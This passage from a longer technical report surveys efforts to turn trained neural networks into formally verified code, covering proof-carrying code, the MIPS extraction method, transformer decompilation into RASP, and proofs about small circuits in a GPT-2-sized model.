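A network can have similar advantages if someone designs it to be proved correct. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, studied 15 small networks whose weights a Claude model had written from plain-language specifications, without training. They proved 12 of them exact over a stated domain. One network checks card numbers, of which there are 10^16, but its answer depends only on a total between 0 and 144, so 145 cases cover them all. Most of the networks use only whole numbers and short binary fractions as weights, so the computer can add in any order without rounding errors. The proofs also depend on correct constants. One of the 12 networks at first gave the wrong weekday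 for every date because the model had written a 4 where it needed a 5.

So the benefit comes from designing for proof, which ordinary training does not do. Code is still the more natural choice in many cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a program is simpler than a network for a standalone rule.

### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want the code to come with its proof attached. This idea, called proof-carrying code, began as a way to protect operating systems. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, described how the kernel, the core of an operating system, can safely run code from an untrusted source:

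1. The kernel has a public safety policy, which might state what memory a program may use.
2. The supplier provides the code together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel checks the proof and runs the code only if the proof is valid.

The supplier's identity and motives do not matter, because if someone tampers with the code, the proof will normally no longer fit it and the check will fail.

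Checking a proof takes little computation because the hard part, finding the steps, has already been done. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a proof checker processes each step only once, so its work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a Metamath proof checker that is only 300 lines long.

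A short checker is also easier to trust. According to *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, early web browsers that ran Java programs had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines of code. At that rate, a 300-line checker would have roughly a one in ten chance of having such a bug, while a million-line program would have more than 300 of them. Users of proof-carrying code have to trust the safety specification as well as the checker.

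Early proof-carrying code dealt with basic properties, such as type safety, which prevents a program from treating one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to the safety requirements of powerful AI, and they want hardware that runs code only if it comes with a suitable proof. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

Producing the proofs has been the main obstacle. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) notes that verified software typically comes from new projects where people develop the code and proof together, using methods that take years to establish. Developers have relied on review and testing for most of the software they release.

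### Early tests of the two routes

The code still needs an algorithm, which could come from self-export, in which the model turns its own knowledge into code, or from artificial neuroscience, in which a second AI examines the model's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that exporting all of a model's knowledge may require human-level AI. Less capable models may still be able to export some of theirs, and current models already write good programs for simple video games when given the game's source code.

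Models may be worse at writing out knowledge that is hard to put into rules. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, without tools or any images. Its networks were right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a network of the same design trained on images and 82% for a simple program that compares each image with the average image of each digit. This is not a direct test of self-export, because the task was to write weights rather than a program. But a program would also need a good description of what digits look like, and that was probably the difficult part.

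Goworek and colleagues also tried artificial neuroscience on a network that plays Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. Astra had written the network. The researchers gave its weights to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately and told them not to run it. Within about six minutes, each had produced a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. However, they were recovering a program that a model had put there. Astra had built the network around an explicit strategy, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero.

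Networks produced by ordinary training have been much harder to read. Astra examined one that had learned a version of Whac-A-Mole and found the nine holes on the board, but it wrongly concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player has to stand still to hit it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 mistook a network trained on satellite images for one trained on animal photographs. The model did accurate arithmetic on parts of the network but filled the gaps with guesses based on well-known datasets. The models had no tools in these two tests, unlike in the Breakout test, which may explain part of the difference.

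Tools do help with simple questions. In *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), models could use numerical software, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1 on reading tasks such as identifying the environment in which a small network was trained. Recovering the algorithm the network uses is much harder.

### Replacing the network or describing it

What a proof about extracted code is worth depends on whether the code or the network runs afterwards. Write N for the network, C for the code and D for the stated domain. A proof about the code shows that

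for all x in D, C(x) meets the specification

If developers run C, nothing more is needed. If they continue to run N, they also need a proof that

for all x in D, N(x) = C(x)

Suppose a bank uses a network to approve transfers, and the specification forbids approving any transfer from a frozen account. A program extracted from the network gives the same answer on 99% of the trillion possible inputs, and a proof shows that the program never breaks the rule. If the bank runs the program instead of the network, the rule holds for every input, although the program may handle some legitimate transfers worse than the network did.

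If the bank keeps the network, the guarantee carries over only to inputs where it and the code agree. On the other ten billion inputs, the network might break the rule always, sometimes or never. If transfers were random draws from the domain, the network would break the rule at most 1% of the time, but a thief would look for inputs that make it fail. And if the 99% agreement was measured on a sample, the 1% limit would be only an estimate.

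In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a similar argument about models used for decisions such as parole. She points out that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that one that matched the model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary.

As with a replacement network, a proof that the code's outputs stay within a small enough margin of the original network's can replace a proof that they are identical. But either proof requires analysing the whole network, the computationally demanding task that extracting code was meant to avoid. Extraction therefore saves most of this work only if developers stop using the network.

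In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) replaced a network that played a simplified version of the video game Pong with a decision tree, a program made of nested if-then questions. They trained the tree to imitate the network's choices, without using its weights. To show that the tree never loses, they set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The verifier found a case in which the paddle missed the ball. They fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, so the final proof is about a slightly easier game.

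Replacing only part of a network is harder. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) replaced attention heads with short programs. When Somani then retrained a small model, the model produced the right answers again but no longer depended on the programs. In a model the size of GPT-2, Somani therefore trained only parameters that have no effect without the program. The resulting proofs cover 1,280 listed prompts on which the rebuilt circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. They do not apply to the original model.

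A certificate can also describe a network without proving anything about untested inputs. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) issues certificates for blocks of layers extracted from language models. Each extracted block is a copy of the original weights in a standard format, and its certificate records how closely the copy matched the original on a set of prompts. One test on GPT-2 used two prompts. Andric presents these certificates as evidence about the tested prompts, not guarantees for all inputs, so they are not certification in the sense used here.

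### Does the learned knowledge have a compact form?

Rewriting a neural network as code makes it easier to verify only if a much shorter program exists, or one whose parts are simple enough to verify separately. Every network is already a program, a long list of multiplications, additions and simple functions, and copying that list into Python would not make anything easier to prove.

One reason to expect such a program is that networks can handle inputs they have never seen. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a network that learned to add two numbers modulo 113 from about 30% of the possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and did no better than chance on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the others rose quickly, and its weights then contained an algorithm based on angles around a circle. A programmer can write the rule as (a + b) mod 113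 instead of listing all 113² = 12,769 answers in a table.

The essay also argues that the tasks themselves must have structure. To approximate an arbitrary function of a million pixels, a network would need more neurons than there are atoms in the universe. Networks of practical size can classify images, so the functions they learn cannot be arbitrary. This is good evidence of structure, but a structured function may still need a very long program.

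In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked for short programs directly. RASP is a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. If one step in each layer is simplified, a transformer can be translated exactly into their version of RASP, but the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they removed whatever had little effect on the output. This often left a short, readable program for small models that still worked on inputs longer than those in training, but not for models that failed on longer inputs. They counted a program as faithful if it matched the model on at least 90% of inputs, so a proof about such a program would not certify the original model.

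Stored facts limit how compact the rewritten program can be. A million unrelated facts of 20 bits each take up about 2.5 megabytes, and no program can store them in much less. A proof is still possible because the program can keep the facts in a table. One short proof can show that the program always returns the right entry, whatever the table contains, though it cannot show that the entries are true.

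Heuristics are a more serious problem. A network may combine thousands of weak cues, and a program that reproduced them all could be as hard to analyse as the network. In the digit experiment, the simple program stored 7,840 numbers for its average images and was right 82% of the time, while the trained network had about 26,500 parameters and was right 97% of the time. A compact program that matches the network may still exist, but Goworek and colleagues think that most tasks for which people train networks have no program as simple as the one that plays Breakout.

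*Deep learning as program synthesis* argues that a network may look messy only because researchers are examining it at the wrong level. Someone who studied a games console by probing single transistors would probably not discover the game's program, even though it is there. This is a good reason not to conclude that no compact program exists, but certification requires someone to find the program.

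Sometimes a proof can ignore the complicated part of a program. If the last step of a speed controller is min(s, 30), the output never exceeds 30, however the rest of the program calculates s. But engineers could add the same step to a neural network without extracting code from it. Extraction is most useful for requirements that no simple check on the output can enforce, and proofs of those requirements have to account for what the network learned.

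## How was a trained network first turned into verified code automatically?

Tegmark's group at MIT tried out the plan on a small scale in 2024. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). The method trains a small network on a task, extracts the algorithm the network has learned and writes it as a Python program, all without a person inspecting the network. One of the resulting programs, which adds binary numbers, also has a machine-checked proof, but people prepared that proof by hand.

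### What came before MIPS

Researchers had been extracting simple machines from trained networks for more than 30 years. Most worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information between steps in a list of numbers called the hidden state. If the hidden state takes only a limited number of values, the network is a finite-state machine, or finite automaton. Such a machine has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (Watrous and Kuhn, 1991) described a way to extract an automaton from a trained network.

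Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, used a method that resembles the middle part of MIPS. They recorded a network's hidden states, grouped nearby ones into clusters, counted the moves between clusters and kept the common moves as the automaton's rules. They then used the automaton as a reference for testing whether small changes to a string could fool the network. Despite the paper's title, they did not prove anything about code. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, built the automaton from the network's outputs for chosen strings. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to check a recurrent network against an automaton that serves as a specification.

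Two earlier projects came closer to verified code. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees, which are programs, and proved properties of several of them. One tree kept a pole balanced on a moving cart by testing a single condition on the cart and pole. Using a simplified model of the physics, an automatic prover showed in 1.5 seconds that the pole would stay up for the first ten time steps. This tree needed no repair by hand, unlike the one that played Pong. However, none of these trees came from a network's internals.

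In *Deep Distilling*, Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin (2021) converted a type of network designed to be explainable into short programs, some with loops. They describe the code as equivalent to the network, but this is a claim about the conversion method, not a machine-checked proof about a finished program.

The MIPS adder may be the first program that an automatic method extracted from the internals of an ordinary trained network and that someone then proved correct. MIPS was not the first method to extract code from a network automatically, nor was its adder the first extracted program with a proof.

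### Training a small network and tidying it up

MIPS trains its own network for each task. One part of the network combines the old hidden state h with the next input x to give a new hidden state h′. Another part turns h′ into an output y:

h′ = update(h, x)

y = readout(h′)

Both parts are small ReLU networks. MIPS searches for the simplest network that can do the task, since a simpler network leaves less to decipher. It can vary the length of the hidden state and the width and depth of both parts, which gives about 75 million possible shapes. For each shape it tries, it trains five networks from different random starting points. It moves to larger shapes until one network gets every answer right on a batch of 65,536 test examples, then searches back for a smaller shape that also works. This search isn't possible for an existing language model, which has to be analyzed as it is.

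Even the smallest successful network has weights that look random, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling every number in the hidden state changes nothing if the weights that read it are halved. MIPS uses this freedom to put the network into a standard form, in five steps that Michaud and colleagues call normalisers:

1. Whitening rescales the hidden state so that it varies equally in every direction, which makes the next calculation more stable.
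2. Jordan normal form, a standard arrangement of a grid of weights, separates the numbers in the hidden state so that they affect each other as little as possible.
3. The Toeplitz step uses the remaining freedom to simplify how inputs enter the hidden state.
4. De-biasing removes constants that have no effect on later hidden states, and adjusts the readout to compensate.
5. Quantisation rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

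The first four steps are meant to preserve the network's behaviour, but rounding can change it. The weight of 1.01 in the earlier maximum example is right at the limit for rounding. Replacing it with 1 would give the exact maximum and correct an error left by training, but the same change would introduce an error if a task required 1.01.

The normalisers can make the final program much simpler. Without them, the program for adding the last five numbers in a list updates five variables with formulas that contain constants such as 190, 472 and 480. With them, it stores those numbers and adds them up.

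### Finding bits and whole numbers in the hidden state

The hidden state still consists of decimal numbers, but the tasks involve only bits and whole numbers. MIPS looks for two patterns that would connect the decimals to the bits and whole numbers.

The first pattern is a set of tight clusters. If the number of clusters is a power of two, MIPS treats each cluster as one combination of bits. It tries every way of matching clusters to combinations and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Four clusters can be matched in 24 ways and eight in 40,320, but 16 can be matched in about 21 trillion, so this step would need a better search to handle many more bits.

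The second pattern is a lattice, or evenly spaced grid. Michaud and colleagues give an example in which the hidden state is a single number with the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbouring values are

3.2 − 1.7 = 1.5

6.2 − 3.2 = 3.0

7.7 − 6.2 = 1.5

The largest number that divides all the gaps is 1.5, so this is the step of the lattice. Each value is a multiple of the step plus an offset of 0.2:

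1.7 = 1.5 × 1 + 0.2

3.2 = 1.5 × 2 + 0.2

6.2 = 1.5 × 4 + 0.2

7.7 = 1.5 × 5 + 0.2

The hidden state therefore represents the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The value for 3 would be 4.7, which does not occur in the data, but MIPS can find the step without it.

The offset is partly arbitrary. An offset of 1.7 would fit equally well and give the numbers 0, 1, 3 and 4. The direction of counting is also arbitrary, which helps explain why some correct programs look strange. For example, the program that adds the last two numbers in a list stores 99 minus the previous number, then subtracts the stored value from 99 to recover the number.

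Hidden states in real networks do not fit a lattice exactly. If the values above were 1.71, 3.19, 6.20 and 7.70, the gaps would be 1.48, 3.01 and 1.50, and the largest number that divides all three exactly would be 0.01, which is too small to be useful. MIPS therefore ignores small remainders. With a tolerance of 0.1, it ignores the 0.05 left after subtracting twice 1.48 from 3.01, and the step again comes out at about 1.5. MIPS tries many tolerances and keeps the lattice that gives the shortest total description of the whole numbers and the remaining errors. When the hidden state contains several numbers, it applies the same idea to areas and volumes instead of gaps.

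The update and the readout are now lookup tables over bits or whole numbers, and MIPS looks for short formulas that reproduce them. For bits, a formula always exists, because "or" can join all the cases in which the answer is 1. For whole numbers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If that fails, it tries every formula of up to six symbols, using operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value. Finally, it inserts the formulas into a standard Python loop. If it found no formula that fits, it still produces a program, but the program gives wrong answers.

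A correct program can be hard to read. A programmer would compute the logical "and" of two bits with a single operation, but the program from MIPS uses a condition with six alternatives, some of which depend on earlier bits that have no effect on the answer.

### The program that adds binary numbers

For binary addition, the network reads two ten-bit strings, lowest digit first, and its hidden state contains two numbers. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states, the points formed four tight clusters, which MIPS represented as two bits. One bit is the output digit and the other is the carry.

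At each position, the network has to combine three bits, namely the next digit of each number and the carry from the previous position. The result depends only on how many of the three are 1:

| Number of 1s | Digit to write | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns contain four different pairs, one for each cluster. MIPS found a formula for each column. The digit is 1 if the number of 1s is odd, and the carry is 1 if there is more than one. With clearer names and one redundant variable removed, the program is:

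```
def add(first, second):
    carry = 0
    digits = []
    for i in range(10):
        digits.append(carry ^ first[i] ^ second[i])
        carry = (carry + first[i] + second[i]) > 1
    return digits
```

The symbol ^ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 here when an odd number of the three bits are 1. To add 3 and 6, the program receives 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0 (lowest digit first), followed by zeros. It writes 1 with no carry, 0 with a carry, 0 with a carry, and then 1. Read in the same order, 1, 0, 0, 1 is 9. Engineers call this method a ripple-carry adder, so the network had rediscovered an existing algorithm.

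### How much of the proof was done by hand

Michaud and colleagues proved the program correct with Dafny, a programming language in which people write a specification alongside the code and an automatic prover tries to show that the code meets it. The appendix to *Opening the AI Black Box* shows that much of the work was still manual. The researchers converted the Python program to Dafny, wrote the specification, and added statements to guide the prover, which confirmed that each statement held for all valid inputs.

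The most important of these statements are loop invariants, which must be true each time the program begins another pass through its loop. If an invariant is true at the start and every pass preserves it, it is still true at the end. For the adder, an invariant has to describe the carry at any position without following the whole calculation up to that point. The researchers found a way to work out the carry from the previous position alone. There is a carry if at least one of the two digits at that previous position was 1, unless the digits differed and the program wrote a 1. If the digits differed and the program wrote a 0, there must have been an incoming carry, so there is an outgoing one too. MIPS has no step that could find such a rule. Michaud and colleagues say that this manual work should ideally be automated.

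They also write that the adder correctly adds any binary numbers, but the proof covers less than that. It requires both inputs to have exactly ten bits, and it compares the program with Dafny's own addition of ten-bit numbers, which drops any carry out of the last position. The proved statement is therefore

output = (first + second) mod 1024

For 700 and 500, the program returns 176 instead of 1,200, and this meets the specification.

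Two ten-bit strings have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, so a computer could have proved the same result by testing them all. The 65,536 examples used to test the network covered at most about 6% of them. Unlike exhaustive testing, a proof with invariants can use the same reasoning for much longer numbers, because the rule for carries stays the same. Two 64-bit strings have about 3 × 10^38 combinations, far too many to test.

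The proof applies to the Dafny version, so anyone who runs the Python program also has to trust the translation. They have to trust Dafny's prover too, which is much larger than the 300-line checker Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind. But, as Tegmark and Omohundro intended, nobody has to trust the network or the extraction.

### Results on 62 tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that involve turning one or two lists of whole numbers into another list, and it produced a fully correct program for 32 of them. They had discarded every task on which their networks did not reach 100% accuracy, so this result measures how often MIPS could extract an algorithm that a network appeared to have learned perfectly. The success rate including training would be lower.

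The journal version sorts the tasks by the part of MIPS that should solve them. Counting the results in each group shows where the method works:

| Type of formula | Tasks | Solved | Example of a solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 | Sum of the last seven numbers |
| Logical, using bits | 15 | 10 | Binary addition |
| Other whole-number formulas | 27 | 5 | Difference between two numbers, ignoring the sign |
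| Beyond the method's intended range | 2 | 0 | None |

More than half of the successes are linear tasks, most of which only require the program to remember or add recent numbers. MIPS extracted a program for addition in base 2 but failed in bases 3 to 7, even though the networks for bases 3 to 5 were almost as small as the binary one. It also failed to extract a program for the running maximum of a list, possibly because none of the operations it can use in formulas picks the larger of two numbers.

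MIPS solved only tasks with hidden states of seven numbers or fewer. It solved none of the five tasks that needed hidden states of 18 to 81 numbers. Even the largest of these is far smaller than the 768 numbers that GPT-2 uses for each token.

For comparison, Michaud and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024. It solved 30, of which MIPS solved 19 and missed 11. MIPS also solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, including binary addition and the sum of the last two numbers. Neither solved the remaining 19.

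GPT-4 Turbo saw one example of an input list and the matching output, with ten numbers in each, and had three attempts to write a correct program. Each network that MIPS trained went through 40 to 80 million examples. But GPT-4 Turbo had learned from a huge amount of human-written code, while MIPS had used none. Michaud and colleagues say their benchmark cannot show that MIPS is better than a language model, only that it can solve some tasks a language model cannot.

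That finding about GPT-4 Turbo is now mainly of historical interest, because current models are much more capable and would probably solve most of the 13 tasks it missed. If one solved all 62, there would be little reason to use MIPS to write these programs. MIPS would still provide evidence that a program can be recovered from a network's hidden states, since a model that writes a program from examples does not examine a network. Current models might also improve MIPS by finding formulas that its simple search misses or by writing the annotations for Dafny.

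Michaud and colleagues released a preprint in 2024, and the journal *Entropy* published the final version that December. The results for every task are the same in both. In the journal version, they added a discussion of earlier work on extracting finite-state machines and reported that a tenfold change in the threshold for recognising a lattice did not affect the results. They also corrected a caption that had swapped the programs made with and without normalisers, and a table that had apparently swapped the sizes of the update and the readout. They kept the statement that the adder works for any binary numbers.

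### When noise hides the whole numbers

Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons why MIPS failed. The first is that a hidden state can be close to a lattice, but not close enough for MIPS to recover every whole number correctly. In one task, the network had to compute the absolute value of the current number minus the absolute value of the previous one. MIPS found most of the whole numbers correctly but got a few entries in the lookup table wrong, so the right formula no longer matched the table.

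In the lattice with a step of 1.5, an error of more than 0.75 moves a value closer to the wrong whole number. A few such mistakes matter because MIPS accepts a formula only if it matches all of the 100 data points it checks. If 1% of the entries in a table are wrong and the 100 points are a random sample, the chance that the correct formula passes is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If 5% are wrong, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Michaud and colleagues note that people can still see the formula in such a table. They suggest training on a smaller range of numbers to reduce the problem.

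Another option is to make the states more distinct during training. Das and Mozer proposed this in the early 1990s. They assumed that a network's true state belongs to a finite set and that inaccurate weights blur it, so they combined training with a clustering method that recovers the true state.

Noise is likely to be a bigger problem in larger networks, because more units contribute small errors and the tables have more entries. An extraction method could tolerate some wrong entries, but it would then have to guess which are mistakes and which are real exceptions to the rule. A wrong guess would produce a program that behaves differently from the network, so a proof about the program would not certify the network.

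### When the network does not use whole numbers

The other failure occurs when a network stores information in continuous quantities. In three of the tasks, the network had to report which number had appeared most often so far, which a programmer would do by counting each number separately. Michaud and colleagues attribute MIPS's failure on these tasks to the networks' use of continuous variables, which do not form the clusters or lattices that MIPS is designed to detect. They suggest adding decimal variables to the extracted programs.

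A method that finds clusters anyway can be misleading. *Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) warned that extraction methods can return finite-state machines that are illusions. This can happen when tiny differences between hidden states grow over time. Suppose a network doubles its hidden state at every step and keeps only the part after the decimal point. The values 0.300 and 0.301 would almost certainly fall into the same cluster. But their difference doubles at each of the next seven steps, after which the values are 0.400 and 0.528. One step later they are 0.800 and 0.056. An automaton that treats the two original values as one state will predict the same future for both and be wrong about at least one of them, though a short test might not reveal the mistake.

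Michaud and colleagues point out that any network with discrete inputs has a finite set of activations in each layer, at least for inputs of limited length. This includes language models, since they read tokens. But the set can be far too large to list. The earlier example has about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and each could in principle produce a different internal state. MIPS works only when a huge number of inputs lead to a few recognisable states.

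Language models may not have such states. The features that researchers find in them vary in strength, and the strength can affect the output. A program that stored these strengths as decimal variables would match the network more naturally, but a proof about it would have to deal with rounding errors, as a proof about the network does. Michaud and colleagues list decimal variables, much larger networks and transformers as tasks for future work.

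## Has program extraction worked beyond toy tasks?

MIPS works only on recurrent networks with very small hidden states, whereas language models are transformers. Researchers have since extracted programs from transformers automatically, but only from small ones they had each trained on a single task. Somani replaced part of a GPT-2-sized model with a program and then proved one narrow behaviour correct. Neither result comes close to turning a whole language model into code.

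### A programming language that resembles a transformer

At every position in a text, an attention head scores that position against itself and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those positions. An MLP then processes each position separately. The operations of the programming language RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) match these steps, so a RASP program describes an algorithm that a transformer could carry out. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, introduced the language in 2021.

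In 2023, Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen made extraction easier by changing the transformer itself. In an ordinary transformer, the heads add their outputs, so it is hard to tell which head contributed what. In their Transformer Programs, each head copies from one position instead of averaging over many, and stores its output as a separate variable with a limited set of possible values. Researchers can then convert the trained network directly into a Python program. The method works only for networks built this way.

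Other researchers practised on networks that contain a known program. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer, and several teams built decompilers to recover the program from those weights. Such networks are useful for testing because the right answer is known. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. But a decompiler that works on Tracr's artificial weights may not work on weights produced by ordinary training.

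### Translating a transformer line by line

Huang and colleagues decompiled transformers that they had trained in the standard way. Their version of RASP has four main operations:

- Select gives a score to every pair of positions.
- Aggregate turns the scores into weights and averages a variable over the positions.
- An element-wise operation applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
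- Project converts a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

Every program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. Individual activations in a transformer often have no clear meaning, but each entry in these variables stands for one token or one position. Most variables in the finished programs keep this property.

An exact translation requires a simpler form of layer normalisation, the step that divides the activations by a measure of their spread, which varies from input to input. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a fixed number. They prove that if this replacement does not change the network's behaviour, a program computed from the network's weights reproduces its outputs exactly. In practice, the replacement is an approximation.

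The program is enormous because it has a separate variable for every route that information can take through the layers. With four heads in each layer, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and finally 20,000. Each head needs a line for every pair of variables that could affect its scores. In the fourth layer, this alone takes

4 × 2,000² = 16,000,000 lines

Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer and a four-layer model to find the most frequent character in a string. The full translation of the one-layer model has 56 lines, and the full translation of the four-layer model has 16,201,616.

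### From 16 million lines to three

To shorten a program, the researchers give each connection in the network a gate. A closed gate sends a constant in place of the information the connection would carry. They then train the gates to leave as few connections open as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original model's.

The method doesn't require writing out all 16 million lines. It first cuts connections between whole components, where each connection corresponds to many lines, and expands only the connections that remain. Finally, where possible, it replaces each remaining grid of learned numbers with a simple rule from a library, such as "the two tokens are the same".

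Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to three lines, and the two versions are equivalent. The first line calculates each character's share of the string, the second uses these shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. In the string "abbcb", b has the largest share, 3/5, so the program predicts b.

Another extracted program copies a list with no repeated tokens. Suppose the list is K, D, M and the model has just written D. The program has already labelled each position with the token before it, so M's position is labelled D. It now finds the position labelled D and outputs the token there, M. Researchers had previously found attention heads that work like this in language models, called induction heads. Here, the extraction method produced the description automatically.

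Many programs still need a person to interpret them. Library rules replaced only 34% of the select operations and 19% of the MLP functions in the published programs. In the program for sorting numbers, for example, one grid has its highest scores where one number is slightly larger than another. Someone has to look at the grid to see that this is how the model finds the next number in order.

### Which models yielded a program

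Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one model still worked on the longer inputs, and the researchers extracted a program for each. They failed on the other three, including binary addition, which MIPS had solved with a recurrent network. The best transformer got only half of the additions right even at the lengths used in training, so it had no correct algorithm to extract.

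They also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets up to a certain depth. Models generalised to longer strings on 14 of them, and nine of the 14 yielded a program. The other five relied on the normalisation step that the translation simplifies. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but not up to 3, so it can fail on a task no harder than others it handles.

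A likely reason for the link with generalisation is that a model can handle longer inputs if it has learned a rule that does not depend on length, and such a rule can often be written as a short program. The link is not exact. Ten models were trained on one copying task from different random starting points, and all ten generalised but only seven yielded a program. For another task, two models yielded a program although none of the ten generalised.

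Huang and colleagues see these failures as a finding about the models, some of which probably rely on heuristics that can't be written as a short program. That is a reasonable scientific interpretation, but it does not help a developer who needs to certify one of those models.

The successes also do not amount to certification, because a program counted as a success if it matched the model on at least 90% of randomly chosen inputs. The average match was about 95%, and the proof of exact translation does not cover the shortened programs. Someone could prove the three-line program correct and run it in place of the model, but the researchers did not set out to do this.

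They doubt that a whole language model has a simple RASP program, because its training data covers so much grammar and knowledge of the world. They think the model may contain short programs for individual tasks, and cite induction heads as a sign of this. They have not tested the idea.

### Looking for one behaviour in a GPT-2-sized model

Somani studied two individual behaviours of this kind. In one task, the model must close a quotation with a single or double mark to match the opening one. In the other, it must close a bracket with the matching square or curly one. An automatic solver proved that small circuits from a transformer with about 8,000 parameters were correct on all 128 possible inputs for each task.

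Somani then trained a model the size of GPT-2, using attention and MLP functions that are easier for a solver to handle, and removed its layer normalisation. Next, Somani searched for circuits that gave the right answer without the rest of the network. In each of three rounds, Somani selected circuits on one set of prompts and tested them on new prompts.

The bracket circuit got 247 of 256 new prompts right in the first round and 255 of 256 in the second. In the third round it got all 512 right, but by then it included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly narrowed down where the behaviour came from. The quotation circuit in that round had only 17 connections but got one of the 512 prompts wrong.

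Both tasks need the same algorithm, which finds the opening mark and copies its type. Somani concludes that the difference comes from how the model spreads the two behaviours over its parts. This is a problem for extraction because a behaviour that a programmer could describe in one line may still involve every attention head.

### Why retraining bypassed the program

Because a single exception invalidates a proof, Somani stopped searching for an exact circuit and built one, using the 1,280 prompts from the third round as the stated domain. Somani gave two attention heads in the quotation circuit short programs that use the tokens and their positions to determine where the heads attend.

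With the programs installed, the model made 23 errors on the 1,280 prompts. Retraining the whole network corrected them, but when Somani then removed both programs, the answers stayed the same. The retrained model no longer depended on the programs, so a proof about them would have shown nothing about how it reached its answers.

This was so easy because the model already had a backup route. With the two original heads switched off, the untouched model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right, so retraining only had to extend that route to the other 24.

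In the small model, Somani had been able to prevent such detours by adding penalties to the training objective, although at first the mechanism simply moved to another head. Penalties did not work at the size of GPT-2. Somani therefore froze the rest of the network and trained only the weights that carry the programs' results into it. In simplified form, the model's answer to a prompt x is

F(x, W p(x))

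where p(x) is the programs' result, W is the set of trainable weights, and F is the frozen remainder of the network. Without the programs, p(x) is zero and the answer is F(x, 0), whatever W is. Training can therefore do nothing to improve the backup route. After this training, the model got all 1,280 prompts right, and without the programs it again got 1,256 right.

One of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections, which lead from the tokens to the first MLP, from there to the remaining program, and from the program to the output. In about 67 seconds, a verifier using exact arithmetic proved four properties of this circuit:

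1. It chooses the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts.
2. Changes to irrelevant content within those prompts do not affect the choice.
3. Each of the three connections is necessary for at least some prompts.
4. The choice stays the same if every number entering the final step changes by up to 0.01.

Somani acknowledges that running the 1,280 prompts would be enough to check the circuit's choices. But the fourth property covers infinitely many possible changes, so it needs a proof.

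The proofs do not apply to the model as Somani first trained it, because a program has replaced one head's learned attention and further training has changed the weights that carry its result. They also describe the circuit with the rest of the network removed, whereas in the complete rebuilt model the backup route still runs alongside it. They compare only the scores of the two quotation marks, so some other token might score higher than both. The solver also found a short artificial input, outside the 1,280 prompts, on which the property fails.

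### Training networks to be easier to read

Another way to get small circuits is to change how the network is trained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes models that OpenAI trained on Python code with nearly all weights set to zero. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

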